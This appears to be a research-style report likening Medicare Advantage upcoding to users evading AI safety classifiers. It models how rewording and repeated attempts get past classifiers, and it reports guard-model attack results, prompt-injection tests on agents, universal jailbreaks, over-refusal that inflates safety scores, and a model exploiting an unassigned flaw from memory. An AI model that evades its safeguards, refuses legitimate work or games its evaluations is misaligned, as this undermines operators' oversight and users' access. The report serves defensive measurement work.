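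KFF's example of a 73-year-old man shows why. His insurer receives $12,000 a year for an average member. If a chart review shows that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, his score before adjustments rises by 0.186. Medicare divides scores by 1.067 to keep the average at 1, so the new diagnosis would bring the insurer $2,092 a year without the cut and $1,968 with it. If the insurer pays a nurse $100 to find the diagnosis, it still gains $1,868 after the cut.

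A uniform cut also penalizes insurers that don't inflate their scores. According to KFF, the difference remaining after Medicare's cut grew from 2% in 2016 to 10% in 2023. MedPAC calculates that Medicare would need a 9.3% cut to cancel out coding intensity in 2026, which would take even more from insurers that code less and still leave the highest coders ahead. MedPAC would rather remove the sources of extra diagnoses first, then adjust for any remaining difference, possibly with larger cuts for insurers that code more.

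### Changing which diagnoses pay

V28 removed about 2,000 codes that insurers could easily use to raise payments, including a group for angina, a type of chest pain. The fifth of Medicare Advantage contracts that coded most intensively had reported angina 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. V28 also sets the same payment for diabetes with and without complications, because insurers had reported the complicated forms far more often than traditional Medicare. An insurer now gains nothing by moving a patient from one of these diabetes groups to another.

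MedPAC calculated that coding intensity in 2024 was about 18% with V24 but only about 9% with V28. The reduction was fairly well targeted. Insurers that coded 20% to 25% above traditional Medicare with V24 lost 11.5 percentage points on average, while those slightly below traditional Medicare lost only 1.6. But the effect varied widely among some similar insurers. Three that had all been just below 15% with V24 ended up at 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% with V28.

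If diabetes with complications is more expensive to treat than diabetes without them, paying the same rate for both now gives insurers too little for members with complications and too much for those without. Medicare accepted less precise payments to make them harder to manipulate.

Whether the improvement lasts depends on how insurers respond. When Medicare introduced an earlier model between 2014 and 2016, coding intensity fell by about 2.5 percentage points, but MedPAC saw faster growth during the changeover. Correa and Patil report in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over* that companies already sell training, manuals and software for coding under V28. They expect insurers to adapt because the basic incentive hasn't changed.

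For 2027, CMS has also decided to stop paying for diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which insurers don't connect to any visit with a doctor. It expects this to reduce payments by about 1.5%. KFF found that only a third of the diagnoses added by chart reviews in 2022 were unlinked, and insurers may be able to link more of them to a visit. Unlinked reviews raised risk scores by an estimated 1.8% in 2021 (Brookings, 2026), so CMS seems to assume that insurers will recover little of the lost money, unless the effect of these reviews has grown a lot since then.

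CMS had proposed another update to the risk model for 2027 but postponed it. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments*, payments per member will rise by nearly 5% that year, or about $26 billion in total, and about half of the increase comes from rising risk scores.

### Audits and lawsuits

Medicare also checks some diagnoses against patients' charts. These audits have found many unsupported codes but recovered little money. Audits of payments for 2007 found that most of the contracts examined had overpayments of well over 10%. CMS recovered only $13.7 million from 37 contracts, because it reclaimed overpayments only for the 7,437 people sampled. It didn't audit payments for the next three years.

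An auditor can demand a much larger repayment by extrapolating from a sample. Suppose an audit of 201 members finds an average overpayment of $500, and the contract has 50,000 similar members. The insurer would owe about $100,000 for the sample alone, or $25 million if the auditor extrapolates to everyone. An insurer could treat $100,000 as a cost of doing business but would have a strong reason to avoid owing $25 million.

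CMS adopted extrapolation in 2023, for payments from 2018 onwards. The insurer Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court struck down the rule because of how CMS had made it. CMS has appealed. It has also expanded the audits, from 58 contracts for 2018 to 355 for 2019. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* proposes ranking contracts by coding intensity so that auditors can start with the most suspicious ones.

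More audits would catch unsupported codes, but much of the $22 billion may come from codes that the patient's chart supports. MedPAC says the share that comes from unsupported codes is unknown.

The Justice Department and whistleblowers have also sued insurers, in several cases alleging that they searched charts for diagnoses to add and ignored evidence that codes they had already submitted were wrong. A review that looks only for missing codes can raise the payment but never lower it, which would produce the same imbalance that Hsia and colleagues found in hospitals. In 2023 Cigna agreed to pay about $172 million to settle claims that included this allegation, without admitting liability. The settlement doesn't show how much such cases change other insurers' behaviour.

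### AI in the search for diagnoses

Software can make the search for missing diagnoses much cheaper. MedPAC cites companies' publications from 2020 as evidence that some insurers and their contractors use AI to choose the charts most likely to bring in money. KFF reported in July 2026 that insurers sometimes use AI tools for chart reviews, and that chart reviews of all kinds raise payments for one in six Medicare Advantage members. Correa and Patil describe AI products made for V28.

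This is evidence that insurers use AI to find diagnoses that increase their payments, but it doesn't show how much AI has raised coding intensity. MedPAC divides the extra coding into health risk assessments, chart reviews and everything else, with no separate category for AI. If an AI program finds a diagnosis that a nurse would also have found, it has made the review cheaper but hasn't changed the payment.

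AI note-taking is harder to judge. Software that listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note may record an illness that the patient mentioned in passing and a busy doctor would have left out, and the extra code could be accurate. If doctors in both Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare used such software and their patients' risk scores all rose by 5%, MedPAC's measure of coding intensity would show no change, because it compares the two programs. If mainly Medicare Advantage doctors used it, coding intensity would rise even if nobody had upcoded. To find out whether the patients were sicker, researchers could follow the same doctors before and after they started using it and compare the new diagnoses with prescriptions and laboratory results.

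## Does upcoding predict how people will try to get past a safety classifier?

When some codes began to pay more than others, hospitals and insurers changed what they recorded. A hospital gets a higher payment, for example, when "altered mental status" becomes "metabolic encephalopathy". Someone who wants a restricted answer from a chatbot has a similar reason to change a request, because they can get a working exploit if the system classifies the request as authorized security testing.

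Upcoding is a good guide to where people will try to get past a safety classifier. They will try hardest where a small change of wording brings a large gain, and they will adapt when the rule changes. How often they will succeed is harder to predict from upcoding, because a hospital bills under its own name and leaves records, while a chatbot user may be anonymous and can try again within seconds.

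### Changing the features to fit the rule

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game. An institution first publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Each person can then spend money or effort to change those features before the classifier sees them. For example, a school might choose pupils by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody reads.

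Let x be a person's true features, y the features they present, and c(x, y) the cost of getting from one to the other. The classifier f gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Each person chooses the y that maximizes

f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected person changes their features only if some change that gets them accepted has a cost below 2. A person the classifier already accepts changes nothing. The institution wants each person to get the result their original features deserve.

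Suppose 200 people ask a chatbot for the same kind of restricted help, and half of them have an honest purpose. A classifier scores each request for how much it looks like professional work, and the operator grants requests that score at least 6. The table shows how many people would get each score if nobody adjusted their wording.

| Score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest people | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
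| Dishonest people | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The system would then accept 90 honest people and 10 dishonest ones, and classify 180 of the 200 correctly (90%). Suppose everyone would spend up to 20 minutes to get an answer, and raising a score by one point takes 8 minutes. People will then add at most two points. The system now also accepts everyone who starts at 4 or 5, for a total of all 100 honest people and 60 dishonest ones, and its accuracy falls to 70%.

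If the operator raises the threshold to 8, only people who start at 6 or higher will find it worth reaching. The system again accepts 90 honest people and 10 dishonest ones, and accuracy returns to 90%. When raising a score takes this kind of effort, Hardt and colleagues' method similarly raises the threshold by as much as people are willing to raise their scores.

But 60 honest people now have to rewrite requests that were good enough before. Half of them spend 16 minutes and half spend 8, which adds up to 12 hours. With the old threshold, only 10 honest people had to rewrite their requests, and they spent 80 minutes in total.

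In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define social burden as the average effort deserving people need to be accepted, including those who would give up instead. In the example, the social burden rises from 0.8 minutes to 9.6. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of functions for measuring effort, an institution always increases this burden when it adjusts its threshold to classify more accurately despite gaming. They suggest that institutions will often do better with a threshold between the two extremes.

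The burden can also fall unevenly. If people writing in a second language need 12 minutes per point, an honest writer who starts at 6 would need 24 minutes to reach the new threshold and would give up. If there were few such people, overall accuracy would barely change.

*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to social media. In its model, users gain attention by following a harmful trend but are worse off the further they stray from what they meant to say. If the filter would block the version a user prefers, and the user's original message was acceptable, the user publishes the closest version the filter allows. Posts therefore cluster just inside the filter's limit, as recorded German birth weights did just below the payment thresholds. Ahmadi and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data, so this isn't evidence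 about real users. A chatbot's operator could check for this clustering by looking for an unusual number of requests that score just short of being blocked.

Some of this adjustment is harmless or even good. Ahmadi and colleagues count it as beneficial when a user changes a rule-breaking post so that it complies. The safety system has worked if the thief who wanted to break into the clinic's portal settles for a general explanation of login security, but it has failed if the thief gets the same script by telling a more convincing story.

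### What a false statement costs

In strategic classification, how much people game a classifier depends on what they have to give up to do it. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can get past a filter by removing a link to malware, but then the message can't deliver the malware. Because evasion meant giving something up, their method could beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

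Chatbot users have to ask for something that will produce the answer they want, but they can usually change their stated identity and purpose easily. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that safety systems can't rely on this context because an attacker can easily make it up. But a script that breaks into a clinic's portal works the same whatever story the user tells, which is a good reason for a system to classify answers as well as requests.

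A false diagnosis usually takes more effort, because a doctor has to put it in the record, where nurses' notes and test results may contradict it. But hospitals and insurers have some control over that record. According to the US Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government accused Kaiser of searching patients' histories for diagnoses it hadn't reported, pressing doctors to add them to the notes of past visits, sometimes more than a year later, and linking bonuses to these additions. The alleged conduct lasted from 2009 to 2018, and Kaiser settled in January 2026 with no finding of liability. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* calls the settlement the largest of its kind to date.

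The alleged scheme depended on many doctors and left additions in patients' charts. Two former employees sued on the government's behalf and will receive $95 million of the settlement. Someone using a chatbot alone has no colleagues who might report them, and the main record of their attempts is in the operator's logs.

### How quickly people learn the result

Hospitals know the rules in advance, because Medicare publishes its coding guidelines and prices. But they and insurers learn slowly whether a doubtful code will survive an audit. In a CMS memo, *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, Ferraina (2026) says the agency is several years behind on these audits. Its last significant recovery from them was for payments made in 2007. Its audits for 2011 to 2013 found overpayment rates of 5% to 8%, and in January 2026 it was only about to start collecting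 the money.

Chatbot users, by contrast, often can't see the exact rule but learn the result of each attempt almost at once. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is a weak defence because outsiders can often work out how a classifier behaves from its decisions. Secrecy also makes planning harder for the operator. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that if people have to guess the rule, the institution no longer knows how they will respond. Most methods for resisting gaming assume that people know the classifier and respond to it exactly.

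The slow audits also show that being identifiable and keeping records isn't much of a deterrent by itself. Federal estimates in Ferraina's memo suggest that Medicare may overpay private insurers by about $17 billion a year because of unsupported diagnoses. Auditors can easily identify those insurers and inspect their charts, but for years CMS recovered almost nothing.

### What happens after fifty tries

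Suppose a safety system wrongly grants 2% of a determined user's attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

If each attempt to get past a classifier has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 64% for fifty. A user who wants one dangerous answer can stop after the first success. An insurer can also submit many doubtful codes, but each one pays only for its own patient, and a large number forms a pattern that an auditor can find.

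Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher than 64%. It would be lower if the system handled some requests far better than others. Suppose a fifth of users have a request that the system grants on 10% of attempts, and the rest have requests it never grants, however they word them. The average is still 2% per attempt, but after fifty attempts each, only about 20% of users will have succeeded, because nearly all of the first group will have got through and none of the others.

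The figure would be higher if users learned from refusals. If each of their first ten attempts had a 2% chance of success and each of the next forty had a 4% chance, 84% of users would succeed at least once.

One person's success can also help others. OpenAI uses the term "universal jailbreak" for an attack that works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. It expects any deep learning model to have some universal jailbreaks, so it tries to make them slow and difficult to find. Once someone publishes one, the next user may have a nearly 100% chance of succeeding on the first attempt.

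Upcoding methods spread through training courses and software, but an insurer still needs patients whose charts could plausibly support the diagnosis. When a wording gets past a safety classifier, anyone can copy it the same day. Defenders can also respond faster. OpenAI retests its models on attacks from earlier testing periods and has a team to respond to new ones, whereas Medicare took three years to phase in the risk model that removed some of the most inflated codes.

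### How well guard models resist

Kang and colleagues, who built the POLY-GUARD benchmark, also took unsafe examples that five leading guard models had all flagged correctly and altered them to mislead the models while keeping the violation. WildGuard then labelled 19.8% of the altered examples safe, the larger Granite Guardian model labelled 92.8% safe, and the other three each labelled between 64% and 78% safe. These errors are in addition to the models' ordinary mistakes, since all five had caught the original examples.

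Classifiers that score about equally well on ordinary text can differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In finance, Kang and colleagues found that WildGuard and the larger Granite Guardian had almost the same F1 before the attacks, 86.5% and 85.0%. Under attack, WildGuard missed 3.6% of the finance examples it had previously caught, and Granite Guardian missed 84.2% of those it had caught.

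Kang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often where the harm was more severe. They compared practices that the European Union's AI Act bans outright with less strictly regulated ones, such as bias in insurance, and WildGuard's failure rate in the banned categories was close to zero. They suggest that severe harms have clearer boundaries and that developers train models on them more thoroughly. Strategic classification suggests another possible reason, that people can't disguise a severe request without losing more of what they want, but this can't be the main reason here because the altered examples kept the original violation.

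Safety classifiers differ from hospital coding, where a bigger payment brought more upcoding. A severe category may attract more determined attackers, but it may also be the one where the classifier is hardest to evade.

### How well a chatbot's own refusals resist

A chatbot can refuse a request even if no guard model flags it. OpenAI tested these refusals with its production classifiers switched off, using a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model refused. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models from the same family as Astra.

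| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra looks larger than it would on other attacks, because the attackers designed these prompts to defeat older models. Astra's own scores are more informative. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to create training data, so Astra can't have got such high scores just by learning one attacker's habits.

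Severity made less difference here than in Kang and colleagues' test. All four models refused more of the severe violent requests than the moderate ones, although the gap for GPT-6 Sol was only one point. In biology, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse on the severe requests. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that models handle the most severe requests most safely.

OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which an attacker could read the model's replies and adjust its approach during a conversation. The attacker had n attempts, and the model passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all of them. Astra did better than earlier models. This test is closer to what a persistent user does than a success rate averaged over single prompts.

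Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, measured how often repeated attempts could make an AI agent do something harmful by hiding instructions in outside material, such as a web page. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, these rates would mean about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. But they are averages across scenarios, some of which are probably much easier to attack than others, so they can't be used to calculate the result of fifty attempts. They also measure attacks by outsiders on a user's agent, which may work better or worse than a user's own attempts to get a forbidden answer.

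Other tests covered Astra together with its safeguards. OpenAI searched for attacks, found new ones that got Astra to help develop exploits, and added defences against them. One part of this automated testing took the equivalent of roughly 200,000 hours on a high-end chip. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which stage of the system had blocked them. This is good evidence that finding such an attack now takes a lot of effort, but if many users can copy one successful attack, the effort per user falls.

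### Reviewing accounts

An operator can limit repeated attempts by judging accounts as well as messages. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a user who makes fifty attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending the account after ten failed attempts lowers that chance to 18%, but a user who can open five accounts can still make fifty attempts. How well suspension works therefore depends on how well the operator can recognize returning users.

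OpenAI looks more closely at accounts that reach certain levels of biological, chemical or cybersecurity risk, first with an automated system and in some cases with a human reviewer too. Depending on the result, OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, restrict its access to advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban it. It may also suggest that the user apply for vetted access.

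Many people reach OpenAI's models through another company's app, so banning that company's account would cut off all its customers. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each customer's traffic so that OpenAI can act against one person. It acknowledges that account-level enforcement is coarse and that its systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

Account review is the closest equivalent to a Medicare audit. Both can reveal patterns that a single request or claim wouldn't, and both can lead to a penalty afterwards. The main advantage of account review is speed, since an operator can restrict an account while the user is still trying to get past the classifier, whereas CMS may examine a code years after paying for it.

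### Asking for credentials first

Vetted access serves the same purpose here as documentation does in clinical coding. Wybitul proposes that a system refuse uncertain requests by default but let users unlock particular categories by proving who they are. For moderate risks, a one-time identity check costing less than $2 per user would be enough. For the highest risks, a biologist might need to show an existing certificate for handling dangerous pathogens.

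This would spare honest users some of the burden that a higher threshold imposes. If the operator asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users can either accept the refusal as before or prove who they are and get the answer. They are worse off only if the operator also starts to demand credentials for requests it used to grant. Wybitul estimates that even a badly designed system that demanded credentials for every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

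The proposal links people's names to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Some legitimate researchers also live in countries that don't offer the required certificate. Wybitul hasn't tested the framework with users.

OpenAI's programs for vetted users work in a similar way. Organizations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity to request access for cybersecurity work. To use Daybreak Blue, members must turn on extra account security, which should make stolen accounts less common. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 76.9% of tasks that simulate authorized attacks, compared with 7.4% without it. Even after approving users, OpenAI monitors them and blocks the highest-risk requests.

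Credentials also give users more to lose by making a false statement. Suppose access is worth $50,000 a year to a laboratory, and the operator detects one misuse in ten and cancels the account. Each misuse then costs the laboratory $5,000 on average. An anonymous user facing the same risk would lose only an account that takes five minutes to replace. The comparison with upcoding therefore fits vetted users best. They are identifiable and have a record and something to lose, but they may still misuse their access if nobody checks.

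A security tester's documentation is less specific than a hospital's. According to Ferraina, an insurer needs one valid medical record to support payment for a diagnosis, whereas a tester's approval covers many later requests.

### Developers also gain from favourable labels

Developers, like users, benefit when a classifier gives the label they want. They want their models to look safe and capable, and they often run and grade the published tests themselves, much as hospitals assign the codes on their own bills. A developer can raise a score by improving the model or by finding something that earns points for the wrong reason.

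This can happen on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. Graders check each answer against a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to score. On the version for clinicians, OpenAI now subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8 and Astra's from 68.2 to 64.7. Medicare's 5.9% cut is a similar correction, but it applies equally to insurers that don't inflate their scores, while HealthBench's depends on the length of each model's answers.

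A safety test that counts only refusals has a similar weakness, because a model that refused everything would get full marks. OpenAI notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. That may partly explain why Luna refused more of the cybersecurity attacks than GPT-6 Sol did. SecureBio's test also reports how many benign requests a system allows, so readers can see when a system scores well by refusing too much.

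Evaluators can also favour a classifier through how they count uncertain labels, such as Qwen Guard's "controversial" label in Harsh and colleagues' comparison. Those researchers had no obvious stake in the result, but a developer who made the same choice after seeing both rankings would have one.

Fresh test items can show whether a high score reflects a general ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI thinks some of those flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. A developer could likewise test a safety classifier on requests that people wrote after it was trained.

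## How can the failure rate of a safety classifier be estimated?

A safety classifier can pick the wrong category and still trigger the right response, because many categories share a rule. Three hospital studies measured how many records had wrong codes and how many of those mistakes changed the payment group.

In 2021, hospitals in Crete began to use Greece's new diagnosis-related group (DRG) system. Auditors later compared the codes for 133,922 of the first year's stays with the patients' files. *Achieving Robust Medical Coding in DRGs Systems* (Platis, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2024) reports that 21.8% of the stays needed coding changes, but only 6.7% moved to a different DRG. The changes therefore affected payment for about 31% of the corrected stays. Among stays of more than one day, 43.0% needed changes and 12.4% moved, so the share was similar, at 29%.

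An earlier audit at a Malaysian teaching hospital gave a very different result. For *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding* (Zafirah, Nur and colleagues, 2018), a senior coder from outside the hospital recoded 464 records from 2013 and found at least one error in 415. Of those 415 records, 307 (74%) moved to a different group. The hospital's own coders had worked from admission forms and discharge summaries, while the outside coder read all the case notes. In a Chinese study, *Comprehensive evaluation of disease coding quality in gastroenterology*, the results table shows that 35 of 66 errors (53%) changed the group, although the text gives a higher count.

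The Malaysian errors also varied widely in cost. With the correct codes, the hospital could have earned 654,304 ringgit more, an increase of 39%. One newborn accounted for about a third of that. The baby's stay was coded as a normal-weight birth, worth 3,292 ringgit, but it belonged in the group for babies under 1,000 grams who need complex surgery, worth 233,319 ringgit. An estimate of a classifier's failure rate therefore has to count the mistakes that change a decision and weight them by the harm they do.

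### Counting decision errors

Let p(i, j) be the share of all requests that belong in category i and that the classifier puts in category j. Let d(i, j) be 1 if the two categories have different rules and 0 if they have the same rule. The decision error rate is then

D = Σ p(i, j) × d(i, j), summed over all pairs of i and j

"Harmless" is also a category, and its rule is that the chatbot answers normally. The formula therefore includes both harmful requests that the classifier misses and harmless requests that it flags.

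Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, a classifier labels 6 weapons requests as violent crime, 3 self-harm requests as violent crime, and 5 harmless requests as self-harm. The operator refuses requests about weapons or violent crime and shows a helpline for self-harm. The classifier makes 14 mistakes, but only 8 change the response, so D is 0.8%. If the operator later writes a separate rule for weapons, D rises to 1.4% with the same classifier and requests. If the rule also depends on who is asking, i and j have to include the user's access level.

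To weigh the errors by harm, replace d(i, j) with a cost:

expected cost per request = Σ p(i, j) × C(a(j), i)

Here a(j) is the action the system takes for category j, and C(a(j), i) is the cost of that action when the request really belongs in category i. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026) uses a table of such costs to choose the action itself. Suppose a classifier gives a request a 3% chance of seeking help with a nerve agent and a 97% chance of being chemistry homework. If refusing homework costs 1 unit and helping with the nerve agent costs 1,000, answering has an expected cost of 30 and refusing has an expected cost of 0.97. The system should therefore refuse, even though the request is very likely harmless. The costs in TUPLE-Bench are invented, so an operator would have to supply real ones.

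### A million requests

The inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, and 5,000 of them (0.5%) belong in categories the operator blocks. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it flags 1% of harmless requests.

- It correctly flags 5,000 × 0.90 = 4,500 harmful requests and misses 500.
- It wrongly flags 995,000 × 0.01 = 9,950 harmless requests.
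- Its precision is 4,500 / (4,500 + 9,950), or about 31%.

Fine-tuned guard models score about 70% on naming categories, so suppose that 30% of the 4,500 true flags get the wrong category. Suppose also, as in the Greek audit, that 31% of those errors change which rule applies. That adds about 420 wrong decisions (4,500 × 0.30 × 0.31), bringing the total to roughly 10,870 and D to about 1.1%.

The system's decisions are right 98.9% of the time, but a system that allowed everything would be right 99.5% of the time. The EU's Digital Services Act permits this kind of misleading figure because it requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a simple keyword filter that was almost 95% accurate on a large set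 of news comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Misses | False alarms | Wrong rule on a true flag | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9,950 | 419 | 10,869 | 31% |
| Harmful share 0.1% instead of 0.5% | 100 | 9,990 | 84 | 10,174 | 8% |
| Recall 80% instead of 90% | 1,000 | 9,950 | 372 | 11,322 | 29% |
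| False-positive rate 0.1% instead of 1% | 500 | 995 | 419 | 1,914 | 82% |
| Wrong category on 15% of true flags instead of 30% | 500 | 9,950 | 209 | 10,659 | 31% |
| Different rule in 74% of those cases instead of 31% | 500 | 9,950 | 999 | 11,449 | 31% |

The false-positive rate affects the total far more than anything else, because there are 199 harmless requests for every harmful one. Hospitals that screen for rare coding errors also have low precision. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* describes a Korean program that flagged 576 of 17,138 items for review. Coders confirmed only 50 of the flagged items (8.7%) as errors.

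A false-positive rate of 1% may be too pessimistic for a well-tuned system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran a new classifier system on real traffic for a month in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that verdicts are recorded without affecting users. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, so it produced at most 500 false alarms per million requests.

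Small tests can't establish a rate that low. In *BELLS-O*, one of Alibaba's Qwen guard models flagged none of the 300 benign requests. When a test finds no errors in n independent items, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 300 items that is 1%, which would produce all 9,950 false alarms in the example. Those 300 requests were also unambiguous by design. On benign requests written in the style of a jailbreak, the median false-positive rate was 14.2% for general-purpose models and 50.4% for specialized detectors. If 1% of an operator's harmless traffic were written that way, those requests alone would produce between about 1,400 and 5,000 false alarms per million requests.

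### Weighing misses against false alarms

In the total, refusing a novelist's question counts as much as giving out a working recipe for a toxin. Suppose instead that a false alarm has a weight of 1, a wrong rule on a true flag 10, and a miss 100. The weighted total for the original example is then about 64,000, and misses make up 78% of it. Recall now matters most, since lowering it to 80% raises the total to about 114,000, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% only lowers the total to about 55,000.

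An operator should work on recall if one miss is worse than about 20 false alarms, and on false alarms otherwise, since there are 9,950 false alarms and 500 misses. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) recommends estimating a range for how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm when the full harm of each is too hard to establish. A range is often enough, because an operator who can't decide whether a missed request about biological weapons is 500 or 50,000 times as bad as a refused biology question should work on recall either way. For profanity, the ratio may well be below 20, in which case the operator should work on false alarms.

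Some mistakes are also more serious than others within the same category. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, give each example its own cost, based for instance on how clearly human labellers agreed about it. Models that were wrong on 5% of examples could have a cost-weighted error of 1.8%, because most of their mistakes were on ambiguous examples with low costs. Giving ambiguous examples low costs makes sense for rude comments but is riskier for dangerous knowledge, because labellers may split evenly over a technical question whose answer would do great harm.

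### Auditing what the classifier flagged and what it didn't

An operator can measure precision cheaply by having experts label a random sample of flagged requests. With 1,000 labels, the estimate in the example would be within about 3 percentage points of the true 31%. The sample would contain about 311 harmful requests, of which about 29 would have been assigned the wrong category. From these, the operator could estimate that the total number of such errors, 419 in the example, is between roughly 270 and 560, but could not learn much about any one rare category.

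Recall takes much more work to measure, because the missed requests are among those the classifier let through. In the example, 985,550 requests pass without a flag, and 500 of them (0.05%) are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests would contain no misses about 60% of the time, so an operator could easily conclude that the classifier was perfect.

Wei and colleagues calculated how many random labels it takes to estimate a rare share to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence:

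| True share | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 865 |
| 1% | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 |

By the same formula, estimating the 0.05% in the example would take about 189,000 labels. The operator would then know that there were between 400 and 600 misses and that recall was between 88% and 92%.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed. The operator uses a score to sort the unflagged requests into groups, samples each group separately, and weights the results by group size. Suppose one group has 20,000 requests and contains 400 of the 500 misses, and the other has 965,550 requests and contains the remaining 100. If the operator divides the labels between the two groups in the best proportion, about 61,000 labels give an estimate as precise as 189,000 labels from a simple random sample. In practice, the operator has to find that proportion with a small pilot sample. The savings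 in Wei and colleagues' simulations were smaller, at up to half of the labels.

A poor score makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because every group is still sampled at random. Labelling only the highest-scoring requests would take less work, but it would never find the misses that have low scores.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, describes a similar system that Pinterest has run every day for more than a year. The system draws posts at random, but with a higher chance for posts that many people saw or that a safety model scored as risky. It then corrects for the unequal chances, so a post that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. A language model labels the sample, and people check a random part of its work.

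Using the scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's samples as when it sampled by views alone. But relying on the scores too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, making the chance of selection proportional to the fourth power of the score gave an interval almost three times as wide as using the score itself. Posts with low scores hardly ever entered the sample, and the few violations among those that did were weighted so heavily that they dominated the estimate. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy area and can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next.

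An overall recall figure can still hide large differences between subject areas. Wei and colleagues used about 400 labels per forum to estimate what share of personal attacks moderators removed on Reddit. Assuming that every removal was justified, recall was about 10% on a politics forum and 84% on a legal advice forum. A chatbot's operator would similarly need separate samples for categories such as self-harm and cybersecurity.

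### Working backwards from the number of flags

Operators always know what share of requests their classifier flags. If they also know its recall and false-positive rate, they can calculate what share is really harmful, which is called the prevalence. Flags come from harmful requests that the classifier catches and harmless ones that it gets wrong:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

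Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the classifier flags 14,450 of a million requests, or 1.445%. The formula gives (0.01445 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.005, which matches the 0.5% assumed at the start of the example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers.

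When harm is rare, the estimated prevalence depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 1% but the operator assumes 1.2%, the estimate drops from 0.5% to 0.28%. If the operator assumes 1.5%, the estimate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to count similar comments in scientific reviews and sets negative estimates to zero.

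Dobi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the uncertainty. With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and θ for the corrected prevalence,

variance of θ ≈ [variance of the flagged share + θ² × variance of r + (1 − θ)² × variance of f] / (r − f)²

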